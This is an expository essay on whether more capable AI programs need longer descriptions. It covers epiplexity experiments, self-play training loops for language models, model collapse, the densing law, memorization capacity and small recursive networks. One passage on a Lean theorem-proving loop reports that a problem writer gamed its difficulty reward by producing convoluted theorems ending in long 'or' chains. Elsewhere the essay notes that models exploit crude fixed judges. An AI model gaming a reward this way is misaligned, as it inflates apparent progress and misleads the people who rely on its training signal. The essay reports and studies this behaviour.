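In a second experiment with rule 54, networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some predicted it directly, while others first wrote down the row after every four steps. With little computation, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose as the networks got larger and trained for longer. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave a shorter description of the data, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. This was probably because they had learned the rule itself, which is short, and now had enough computation to apply it repeatedly.

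This result also counts against a sceptic's attempt to repair the length ceiling by replacing length with epiplexity. The repair requires better predictors to have longer models, but here the best predictor had a shorter model than the next-best ones. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops in model length to be rare with natural data, because the underlying rules would take far too much computation to apply.

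A learner may need skills that the program generating its data never uses. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested this idea with random sequences built from eight symbols, using a table that gives the chance that each symbol follows another. The generating program looks up these chances in the table. When the networks saw only part of the table, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols, they learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest by counting which symbols followed which. The estimated epiplexity was higher when some of the table was missing than when all or none of it was, because only then did the networks need both skills.

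### The same chess games in two orders

By the standard measures, the order of a dataset's parts doesn't affect its total information, apart from a small correction for Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues tested whether the order makes a difference for networks. They took a large collection of human chess games from the website Lichess and wrote each one in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them.

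A network can work out the position by following the game if the moves come first, but if the position comes first, it has to predict moves that could lead there, which is harder. Networks with 1 to 160 million parameters were trained on up to 5 billion tokens of each version. The position-first version had higher time-bounded entropy, meaning its games were harder to predict, but it also had higher epiplexity. With little computation, the two versions did not differ.

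The additional structure helped on one of two new tasks. After further training on 50,000 examples, a network that had trained on the position-first version was clearly more accurate than the other network at judging which side was ahead, on a nine-level scale based on Stockfish's evaluations. The two networks did about equally well on hard chess puzzles. The networks had only 10 million parameters, and the gap appeared on the task that depends most directly on understanding a position, the skill that the position-first order trains.

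### Whether more learnable structure makes a better model

Epiplexity measures how much structure a network learns, not whether that structure is relevant to a given task. Finzi and colleagues suggest only that when a network learns more structure, some of it is more likely to be useful elsewhere.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested this suggestion in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter language model on each of five kinds of text, including scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia, and gave all five models seven tests without further training. Models trained on text with higher estimated epiplexity usually did better, with a correlation of 0.88. With only five models, however, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

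They then built EpiSelect, which repeatedly predicts which kind of text would add most to the epiplexity estimate and trains on more of it. The table shows average accuracy on ten tests. ADO is an earlier method that favours text on which loss is falling quickly.

| Parameters | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

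The gains are small, and at the smaller size EpiSelect and ADO are practically tied. EpiSelect also uses a substitute for epiplexity that is easier to calculate, and nobody has proved that raising the substitute raises epiplexity itself. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither of the standard estimators naturally provides a signal that takes little enough computation to guide training batch by batch.

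The second system, EpiGen, needs no new data. One copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, generates text, and another copy learns from it. The generator's reward is the learner's improvement on all the text generated so far. This reward discourages both trivial text and noise. When Su and colleagues instead rewarded text that was easy to predict, the generator became highly repetitive. When they counted the learner's progress only on the latest batch, the generator's output drifted towards noise.

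After further training on seven language tasks, EpiGen's learner averaged 76.7 points, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. But a learner trained on text from an unchanged copy of GPT-2 reached 76.0, so most of the gain didn't depend on epiplexity. The differences between the generators were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Every learner trained on generated text got worse at predicting real text. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) found that epiplexity fluctuated during language-model self-play instead of rising steadily.

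EpiGen's advantage disappeared when both networks started from random weights, and the average score changed by only −0.3 points. AlphaZero also starts from random weights, but the rules of chess determine who won each game. EpiGen's only reward is the learner's progress on text that the generator wrote, so if neither network has learned any language, nothing in the process can teach it to them.

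## Experiments with language models that train on problems they set themselves

AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules determined who had won. Most other skills have no such rules, so a program that sets itself problems needs another way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Since 2025, researchers have built such programs from language models. The model writes problems and tries to solve them, a checker marks the answers, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely. This training raises scores on mathematics and programming tests, but most of the programs stop improving or get worse after a few rounds.

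### A code runner as the checker

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets the problems and solves them. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output, one of which is hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from a few examples.

1. The model looks at some of its earlier tasks and writes a different one. The only example supplied at the start is a program that returns its input unchanged.
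2. Python runs the new program twice and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives two different outputs.
3. The model attempts the task several times, and Python marks the answers.
4. Each correct answer earns the solver a reward of 1. If a fraction s of the attempts succeed, the task's writer earns 1 − s, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. A task that the model solves one time in eight therefore earns 0.875, while trivial and impossible tasks earn nothing.
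5. Training adjusts the model in both roles.

The table gives the average of each model's coding and mathematics scores, on benchmarks that the loop never used for training.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

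The best competing model of the same size, which trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. On tasks like those in its training, the smallest Qwen model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving.

Learning to write better tasks contributed little. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method, and to 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from practice on tasks that the model could write without being trained to.

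### A vote as the checker

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the code runner with a vote. It trains two copies of one model in turn, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes a mathematics question, the Solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers match the most common one, and lower when its question resembles others in the batch. The Solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven answers matched the most common one.

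A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters started with an average mathematics score of 42.6. The next table shows its results and how often the vote was right according to Google's Gemini.

| Round | Mathematics score | Votes that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the fourth round undid part of it. Questions from an untrained Challenger raised the score only to 45.0, so training the Challenger mattered for this model. It mattered less for the 8-billion-parameter version, whose score rose from 48.6 to 53.7 with the full method and to 52.1 with an untrained Challenger.

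The vote that supplied the labels became less reliable as the questions got harder, but wrong labels don't fully explain the decline in performance. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round, when 71% of its labels were right, whereas a model with 4 billion parameters was still improving when 49% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written data also reduces variety and reinforces existing biases. When a single model both set and solved the questions, its performance peaked after one round, and by the third round only 33% of its votes were right.

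### What "no external data" leaves out

Both loops start from models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so "no external data" means only that nobody supplied further problems or answers. AlphaZero's network started from random numbers, which a 32-byte seed can generate, but the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

The loops depend heavily on the weights they start from. The same method raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen Coder's score by 10.2 points and the slightly larger Llama's by 3.2. The Qwen model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had practised only on code, which suggests that the practice drew out abilities the model already partly had. No amount of self-play could teach English to a model that started with random weights, because the meanings of English words are arbitrary.

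These experiments are therefore weaker evidence than AlphaZero that a short program can become capable. They still count against the length ceiling as an explanation of why progress stops. A closed program containing the starting weights, the training code and a Python interpreter can be described in at most about 14 gigabytes, and that limit is the same whether scores are rising or falling.

### Learnable information from round to round

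*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* looks for the explanation in the tasks, using prequential coding to estimate their epiplexity, or learnable structure. The datasets were small, so the researchers made several passes through each one when training a network on it. They took the estimate from the pass at which the network and the remaining unpredictability had the shortest combined description.

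They first had three models each write a fixed set of tasks in the style of Absolute Zero. The tasks written by stronger models had higher estimates of structure. Larger learners absorbed more structure up to a point and then less, a decline the study attributes to memorization. Tasks that required writing a program contained the most structure.

The researchers then ran Absolute Zero's loop for nine rounds with a 3-billion-parameter model. On tasks where the solver had to find a missing input, its average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94, but the estimated epiplexity was about 49,000 bits in both the first round and the last. The solver's reward can therefore rise even when the tasks contain no more for it to learn than they did at the start.

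The fluctuations in between are harder to interpret. For program-writing tasks, the estimate was close to 76,000 bits in five rounds and between 459,000 and 474,000 in the other four. These jumps may reflect which training pass the method selected rather than a real change in the tasks.

The study concludes that a stronger task writer alone won't sustain progress, but it did not test one in the loop. Its theoretical argument is that a task teaches most when it is somewhat harder to solve than to write. If the gap is too large, the task looks like noise to the solver, and if it is too small, there is nothing to learn. A writer that stays the same will therefore eventually run out of useful tasks as the solver improves. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in theorem proving in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. When they left the problem writer untrained, the solver soon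 mastered the kinds of problem the writer produced, and the supply of useful ones shrank.

### When a model copies its own output

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that a model must decay if it learns increasingly from itself. Let P be the distribution of real data and Qₜ the distribution of the model's output in round t. The next model learns to imitate a finite sample from the mixture

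αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ,

where αₜ is the share of the training signal that doesn't depend on the model. Zenil assumes that αₜ shrinks towards zero, and derives two kinds of damage.

The first problem is a loss of variety. If one text in a thousand contains some idea, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that fits the sample closely may then never produce the idea again. The second problem is drift. Each sample's averages are slightly off, and without real data nothing corrects them. If the errors are independent and equally large, the typical drift after 100 rounds is ten times that of one round.

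Experiments on this effect, known as model collapse, support both sides. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, whom Zenil cites, found that models trained on other models' output lose diversity, and that the rarest parts of the data disappear from their output first. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that collapse doesn't occur if each generation adds new data to the earlier data, including the real data.

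Keeping the old data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Suppose that each round adds as many texts as the original collection held. Each new error then counts for less in the growing total, and for an estimated average, the variance of the accumulated error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first round. If each round replaces the data instead, the variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Zenil's equation doesn't cover the case where old data is kept, because it draws all the synthetic text from the latest model.

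*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* interprets collapse as a fall in the entropy or Kolmogorov complexity of the training data. This doesn't revive the length ceiling, even though complexity and ability fall together, because adding random characters to the data would raise its complexity without restoring any ability. And if the model samples with a pseudorandom generator, the weights and a short description of the whole process are enough to specify the data from the beginning, so the data's Kolmogorov complexity can't show the loss.

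Zenil proposes to avoid collapse by searching for short programs that could have generated the data. A model that has seen only 2, 4, 6 and 8 may lose the larger even numbers, but the program "print the even numbers" recovers them. To estimate which explanations are likely, Zenil would run large numbers of small Turing machines and count how often each output appears. This can work only if the true source is simple enough for the search to find.

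A preference for short programs doesn't escape the rule that processing can't increase Shannon information, although Zenil says it does by bringing in information from outside. The list of programs is the same whatever the source of the data, so searching it is just another form of processing. The search can increase usable information, however. A program that lists small Turing machines takes only a few lines, so a closed program could contain it, and the search would require more computation rather than a longer program.

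### When a checker selects the output

Zenil's theorems cover models that copy their own distribution, and he explicitly exempts systems whose checker doesn't depend on that distribution. Such a checker can be part of the same closed program. For example, a Python interpreter packaged with a language model receives nothing from outside, but it runs code the same way however training changes the model. AlphaZero is exempt for the same reason, although it also takes no outside input, which makes it closed for the purposes of Kolmogorov complexity.

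Suppose that a model answers some type of question correctly 30% of the time. If it trains on a random sample of its answers, its expected accuracy stays at 30%. Now let a checker accept right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If the next model imitates the accepted answers exactly, then

new odds of being right = old odds × a/b.

A checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 20. If accuracy starts at 30%, it rises to about 90% after one round and over 99% after two.

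A vote doesn't have this independence. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over many samples will usually pick the wrong one, and training on that result will make it more common. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that once a solver has settled on false answers, rewarding agreement favours corrupted tasks over clean ones, because agreement is easiest on ambiguous questions.

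The same study separates the checker's role in selecting tasks for the training data from its role in rewarding answers. In its experiments, removing the filter on tasks caused irreversible collapse regardless of the reward used. Giving the task writer access to correct answers sped up collapse if the solver's reward still depended on agreement.

### How long the loops keep improving

In the most systematic test from the second half of 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (*When Updating Stops Being Learning*, 2026). With all six, the model improved, levelled off and then got worse. With R-Zero, accuracy on a mathematics test peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15, well below its level in round 2.

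The model also found fewer kinds of solution. Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 500 problems. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems with at least one right answer fell from 75% to 56%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

After each round, they also trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much harder the next round's were to predict. In all six runs, this measure of novelty fell to a low level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. A low score can show that a round mostly repeats the last one, but a high score can't show that a round is worth learning from, because random text would also score as novel. Stopping when novelty fell to that low level raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. In their improved version of the loop, adding outside problems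 after that point gained another 2.1 points.

Other loops have levelled off without declining. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) reports a run in which DeepSeek V4 Flash improved for a few rounds on a question-answering test and then stayed flat until round 40. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, reports accuracy still rising after five rounds, but R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model had also shown gains after three.

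Bailey and colleagues kept a loop improving for much longer, about 200 rounds. Their checker was Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write such proofs and a fixed list of 3,323 theorems to prove. For each unproved theorem, a second copy of the model wrote a related but easier problem, and a third copy, the Guide, scored how relevant and how cleanly stated that problem was.

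Without the Guide, the writer learned to produce problems of suitable difficulty by making them convoluted. Over 80% of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the originals, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. Lean could check the proofs but couldn't detect that the solver learned little from them. When the writer had access to neither the unproved theorems nor the Guide's scores, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original list.

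After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters could prove in four tries per theorem. The comparison favours the small model, which had far more tries and trained on these theorems. But extra attempts weren't the whole explanation, since the loop eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning left unproved.

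This loop needed more help from people than Absolute Zero did, but the help came before the loop started. At 300 bytes each, the 3,323 theorems fill about a megabyte, far less than the model. A closed program could contain the theorems, the model and Lean, and make the same progress. That progress was also slowing, and Bailey and colleagues estimate that the loop would eventually prove about 67% of the list, compared with 65.5% without the Guide.

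Theory gives some reason to expect that better loops could continue for longer. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network. They prove that if the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially even when the problem writer moves through it at random. The result depends on assumptions about what a trained prover can do and how the writer finds neighbouring theorems.

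### Tasks without a reliable checker

Exact checkers also exist outside code and proofs. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) checks answers with software that solves optimization problems. Its model averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.1% when the researchers left the solving role untrained. Other successors bring in outside material. *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies on a search engine, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human examples to R-Zero's loop. These systems are no longer closed, so their gains don't show what a closed program can do.

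Essays and advice have no exact checker. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that learns from pairs of answers, one made to be better than the other, while the task writer and the solver also train. Zenil doubts that learned judges can solve the problem, because a judge that learns from the loop's own output can get worse as that output does, and a model will exploit a fixed but crude standard.

Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing out that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own answers imperfectly. The formula for the odds partly supports them. A judge that accepts right answers only twice as often as wrong ones would raise accuracy from 30% to 93% in five rounds, provided its mistakes were random. But if the judge consistently accepts one kind of wrong answer, each round of training makes that answer more common.

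## Parameter counts and benchmark scores of released models

The sizes and benchmark scores of hundreds of released language models are public, and they show that small recent models beat much larger ones from a few years ago. Other comparisons seem at first to support the sceptics, because the larger model is more capable. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. GPT-2, from 2019, had at most 1.5 billion and could do far less.

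All of these models were trained on outside text, so none is a closed system. Their scores are evidence about the premise that more capable programs need longer descriptions, but not about the rest of the sceptics' argument.

### What a parameter count measures

Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Language models usually lose little ability when their developers round the parameters to 4 bits, so most of the bits in the larger file contribute very little to what the model can do.

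In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much random data small language models could store. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters doubled the file size but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Requential coding, which describes a network through its training, compresses typical language models to about 1 bit per parameter.

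Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The name of Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B indicates 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token. The model's file has to hold all 26 billion, but the number of active parameters determines how much computation each token takes.

A model's file size is only a loose upper bound on its description length, so comparisons between released models mainly test whether better models need bigger files, which is a cruder version of the premise.

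### Size within a generation and across generations

With everything else equal, larger models do better. Developers predict a model's loss with formulas such as

loss = a × N^−α + b × D^−β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. In an influential 2022 study by DeepMind, α was about 0.34, so doubling the parameters cut the first term by about 21%. *Predictable Scale (Part II)* reports training about 1,000 language models to fit a more accurate formula of this kind.

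But the formula also has a term for data, and more data can make up for fewer parameters, as in Meta's Llama models. The table uses the scores Meta published with Llama 3 for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The last column is the usual estimate of training computation, 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU score | Training computation |
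|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.7% | 0.8 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 53.8% | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 66.6% | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 69.7% | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 79.5% | 63 × 10^23 |

Scores rise with size within each generation but not across generations. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily beats the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and nearly matches the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Scores rise steadily with training computation across all five models, so computation predicts their ranking better than description length does. Five models and one test are too few to establish a law, however, and Meta also improved its data between generations.

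### Capability density

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures how fast small models are catching up with larger ones. It defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score.

1. Train six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on different amounts of data.
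2. Fit the formula above to their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.
3. Use larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a benchmark score.
4. Take the score of the model under study and work backwards through both curves, to find how large a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would have to be.
5. Divide that size by the model's actual number of parameters.

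A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models, using five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3.

They then fitted a line to the logarithm of the highest density achieved by each date. Its slope was about 0.0073 per day, so the record density doubled every 95 days. The paper's headline figure is 3.3 months because it rounds the slope slightly differently. A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. Over two years,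 density grows about 155-fold with a 3.3-month doubling time and about 116-fold with a 3.5-month one.

The uncertainty is larger than the gap between those two figures. Xiao and colleagues warn that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models. On MMLU alone, density had doubled only about every 144 days before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The line fits well, with an R² of at least 0.91, but it is fitted only to record holders, and a series of records can never fall. A good fit also doesn't show how the slope would change with other tests.

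The method also relies on a long extrapolation. Gemma-2-9B's effective size is about 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest model trained to fit the loss curve. The reference models were trained on the training data of MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the densest models in the study. Several members of the team had helped develop that model.

The trend is probably real despite these problems. MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B about four months after Mistral's release, with roughly a third of the parameters, and that comparison can be checked without reference models. But "every 3.5 months" describes one set of tests over about two years, and it may not hold for other tests or periods.

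### Open-weight models in late 2026

Small models have kept improving. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best model that fits on a MacBook Pro. Over 24 months, the top score rose from 10 to 47 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The laptop's memory limits the size of the model file, so better hardware can't explain the increase.

| Model | File size | Index score |
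|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air (2025) | 57 gigabytes | 23 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B (2026) | 14 gigabytes | 31 |
| GLM-4.6 (2025) | about 110 gigabytes | 33 |

Gemma's file is a quarter the size of GLM-4.5-Air's and scores higher. GLM-4.6 stays slightly ahead with a file nearly eight times as large.

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is still one of the largest, with about 3 trillion parameters. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports an index score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind the leading proprietary models by the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

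Kimi K3.1 Pro also improved without getting larger. As Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, it is Kimi K3 with further training, so its "3 trillion" parameters are probably K3's 2.8 trillion rounded up. This training brought especially large gains in tasks that involve repeated coding, debugging and revision.

### What else changed along with size

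Parameter counts are public for open models, which makes them convenient to plot, but other things change along with them.

Training data is the most obvious cause of the rise in density, and Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise to larger and better datasets. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

Training a model with the same number of parameters on more data also takes more computation. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a 2026 post signed Benjamin and Lawrence, asks whether the densing law could simply result from developers using ever more computation to train small models. The Llama figures suggest that this explains much of it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took nearly as much training computation as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and got nearly the same score.

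Small models can also learn from large ones, a technique known as distillation. Gemma-2-9B, one of the densest models in the 2024 study, was distilled from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. But distillation doesn't reliably raise density. Gemma-2-9B was the only compressed model Xiao and colleagues examined that had a higher density than its original.

Test questions can leak into the training data, or developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Xiao and colleagues left out models with instruction training for this reason, but acknowledge that the problem also affects the models they kept. *How far behind are open models?* suggests how large the effect could be. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind closed ones on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. If tuning to public tests inflates the scores of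 newer small models in the same way, density has grown more slowly than the law implies.

If the sceptics' premise is that every more capable program must be longer, a single exception refutes it, whatever the cause. More data, more computation or a larger teacher model may explain how an 8-billion-parameter model became so good, but they don't make its file bigger. Of these confounds, only leakage could remove the exception, because the model would then be less capable than its score indicates.

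A correlation between size and score across released models can't show how much of the improvement needed the extra parameters, because companies that can afford to run a trillion parameters can usually also afford more data, computation and engineers. Experiments that change only the size can show that extra parameters help under a given training recipe, but they can't rule out that a better recipe would get the same score from the smaller model.

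### Facts take up space

Storing arbitrary facts does take length, and Morris and colleagues measured how much in language models. They trained hundreds of GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens, which a model can only memorize and whose information content is known exactly. The researchers then calculated how many fewer bits it takes to encode the sequences with each trained model than without it. As the datasets grew, this saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

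At about 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. That is enough for about 760 million random ten-digit telephone numbers.

Other experiments give different rates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in models that memorized random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model, and got about 2 bits per parameter in one case, possibly because training stopped too early to reach the limit. So the rate depends heavily on the set-up, even if storage within a given set-up grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

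Ordinary text is different because it has patterns. Morris and colleagues found that models first memorized the texts they saw. Once the dataset exceeded their capacity, they memorized less and began to learn general patterns that also applied to new text.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity to test how much released models know. The questions, such as when a little-known university was founded, have answers that nobody can work out by reasoning. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes around 9 bits.

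Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Release date made almost no difference among models of equal size, with accuracy rising by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). If the densing law applied to these questions, the rise would have been 1.29 points a month.

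Benjamin and Lawrence checked an earlier version of this work and found serious faults. They judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong, and the scoring code rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper stated otherwise. The test had been used to estimate the sizes of closed models, and correcting the faults reduced its estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. In every check, however, factual recall still rose with model size and did not improve over time among models of the same size.

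The selection of questions remains a weakness. Li sorted them using six models of increasing size and dropped any question that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. This removed about 15% of the questions and necessarily favours larger models. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis of release dates without the open models used for sorting and got the same result, but their analysis still left out the discarded questions. The true link between size and knowledge is probably somewhat weaker than the reported 91%.

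The mixture-of-experts results also fit the idea that facts require storage. Total parameter count predicted factual recall better than active parameter count did, though Benjamin and Lawrence think the difference is smaller than it looks because the active counts cover a narrow range.

Together with the densing law, these findings imply that the two kinds of ability will diverge. If the record density kept doubling every 3.5 months, a 7-million-parameter model would match Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores in about five and a half years. That model might reason well, but at 3.6 bits per parameter it could store only 3 megabytes of facts, less than a small encyclopedia contains.

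### Running time and very small networks

A thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, improves factual recall only slightly. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without this mode. It raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and 12 of the 30 pairs showed no improvement.

Extra computation per answer helps reasoning much more. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published a chart showing that accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily as the model spent more computation on each answer. The model's file stayed the same size throughout, as did the file for Braun's chess network when it searched more positions per move.

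Very small networks can reuse the same few parameters many times. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) describes in *Less is More*, stores a current answer and some working notes as numbers. A two-layer network revises the notes six times and then revises the answer once. Three of these rounds make up one improvement step, or 42 passes through a layer, and the model can take up to 16 steps.

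*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) notes that an earlier network of this type, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had 27 million parameters and scored 40.3%, which beat many commercial language models at the time.

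Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained several versions on 1,000 difficult Sudokus and tested them on 423,000 others.

| Version | Parameters | Layer passes per improvement step | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier network | 27 million | 24 | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 42 | 87.4% |
| With less repetition | 5 million | 12 | 73.7% |
| With four layers and less repetition | 10 million | 48 | 79.5% |
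| With self-attention | 7 million | 42 | 74.7% |

Reducing the repetition lowered the score by almost 14 points without changing the number of parameters. Some of that drop may come from training, since the network also repeated less then. Doubling the number of layers made the network worse, even though it did slightly more computation per step.

These networks are extremely narrow. The Sudoku network can only solve Sudoku, and its design had to suit the puzzle too, because self-attention, which the ARC version uses, lowered the Sudoku score. The tiny model scored only 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and leading language models have since scored far higher on both tests. A conventional program of a few dozen lines, which fills in digits and backtracks when it gets stuck, solves every Sudoku. Among the three programs, performance on Sudoku falls as length increases.

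### Skill at compression

The most promising link between information theory and intelligence is how well a model compresses text. Researchers measure this in bits per character, the average number of bits a model needs per token multiplied by the number of tokens per character. If a model needs 2.4 bits per token and each token averages four characters, it needs 0.6 bits per character.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared this figure with benchmark scores for a range of language models. The correlations were −0.88 for HellaSwag (common sense), −0.89 for MMLU and −0.95 for TriviaQA (general knowledge). They are negative because better compression means fewer bits. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), which studied programming ability, found a logarithmic relationship instead of a linear one, but models that compressed better still tended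 to score higher.

This is good evidence that prediction and benchmark performance go together, since a model that predicts the right answer to a question will usually give it. But it doesn't link either skill to program length, because bits per character leave out the size of the compressor. At 0.6 bits per character, a gigabyte of English shrinks to 75 megabytes, but restoring it also requires the model, which may take up 14 gigabytes.

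In *SuperARC*, published in *Nature Communications*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for treating compression as intelligence. They argue that anyone who can reduce a set of observations to a short rule, and then use the rule to predict new ones, must understand the observations at some level. Newton's mechanics, for example, compresses many records of planetary motion. They also prove that compression and prediction are equivalent for sequences, provided that compression means finding a program and not just statistical regularities.

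Their test gives a language model 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asks for a formula that reproduces each one. A correct answer can simply copy the sequence, list the positions of the ones, or do something more insightful. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁ is the share of insightful answers, ρ₂ the share that list positions and ρ₃ the share that copy. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the formulas are simpler than the sequences. A model that copied every sequence would thus get at most 0.01.

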